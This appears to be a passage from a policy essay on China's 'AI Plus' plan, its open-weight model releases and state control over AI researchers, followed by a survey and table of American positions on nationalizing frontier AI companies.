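China's main AI policy is a plan to spread the use of AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan, "AI Plus", in August 2025 to bring AI into research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It set a target of more than 70 per cent "penetration" for AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These figures are hard to check because "penetration" could mean anything from occasional use to complete reorganization. But local officials compete to meet national targets, so even a vague one can have a large effect. The plan also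 supports open-source development.

The Chinese government has let companies publish the weights of very capable models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, even though GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. It probably would not have allowed this if it thought national security depended on keeping such abilities to itself.

But China is behind at the frontier, so it gives up little by publishing its models, and doing so reduces what American companies can charge. Publishing also gets around China's shortage of chips, since foreign users run the models on their own machines. China might become more secretive if it took the lead. Some Chinese companies already are, for commercial reasons. Alibaba, for example, has not published the weights of some of its strongest models.

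The Chinese government is much stricter with people and companies in AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and other news reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. China's commerce ministry soon began reviewing whether the deal complied with its technology export rules.

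In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their models and pass a security assessment that covers political content. State-backed funds also own 1 per cent "golden shares", which come with a board seat, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba.

China therefore gives away finished models but holds on to the teams that can make the next ones. This makes sense if weights soon lose their value and much of the know-how for building them stays in people's heads. It also shows how much control a state can have over developers without owning them. A government that can restrict researchers' travel, appoint directors and approve products has less to gain from buying them, so China's restraint is weaker evidence against takeovers than it first appears.

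Ball argues that this control hurts Chinese technology companies abroad, where they struggle to win customers partly because everyone regards them as assets of the Chinese military. When he worked in government, he used to tell foreign officials who doubted the US government's reliability that they would be dealing with Microsoft, a stable company with its own interests. He fears that punishing Anthropic for its terms undermines that assurance. Chinese open-weight models partly avoid this distrust of Chinese companies, because a foreign firm can run them without continuing to deal with the company that made them.

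### Who wants nationalization, and why

People on both sides of the American debate mostly give reasons unrelated to keeping models from foreign rivals. Among those who favour more state control, only Leopold Aschenbrenner relies heavily on the risk that China could steal secrets. Spencer Ackerman, Ben Thompson, Noah Smith and Sanders are more concerned with who holds power or receives the wealth within the United States.

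Their opponents are similarly divided. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, responded to Sanders's bill by warning that nationalization would help corporate and government power merge faster. He said that the United States could beat China and still end up with a Chinese-style system for monitoring its citizens. The R Street Institute expects political favouritism. Ball objects to the government trying to destroy a company that declines its terms, which he considers an attack on private property and free speech. Patel and the former laboratory employee jhallard base their arguments more on the technology. They expect competitors to catch up and captured models to lose their value.

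| Person or group | Position | Main reason | Does the reason depend on keeping models from rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | For a government project | China could steal the secrets of private companies | Yes |
| Thompson and Smith | For state authority over very powerful AI | The state must have a monopoly on force | No, but a few organizations must hold the best models |
| Ackerman | For nationalization | Oligarchs should not control such a weapon | No, but a few organizations must hold the best models |
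| Sanders | For a public fund with half the shares | The public should share the gains | No, but the companies must become profitable |
| Patel | Against | Several companies can supply frontier AI | Yes |
| jhallard | Doubtful that it would work | A seized model soon falls behind | Yes |
| Sacks | Against | It would merge corporate and government power | No |
| R Street Institute | Against | Officials would favour their friends | No |
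| Ball | Against coercing developers | It harms property rights, free speech and foreign trust | No |

New measurements of how long a lead lasts could change the minds of Aschenbrenner, Patel and jhallard, but would matter little to Sanders or Sacks. Even if open-weight models caught up completely, Sanders could still want a public share of any remaining profits, and Sacks could still fear a government that owned AI companies.

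The Anthropic dispute gives some support to Sacks's argument. A private company refused to help with mass surveillance, and a court protected its right to say why. A state-owned laboratory would have found that much harder. But the protection was incomplete, because the Pentagon found another supplier within days and could eventually use open-weight models, which nobody can withhold.
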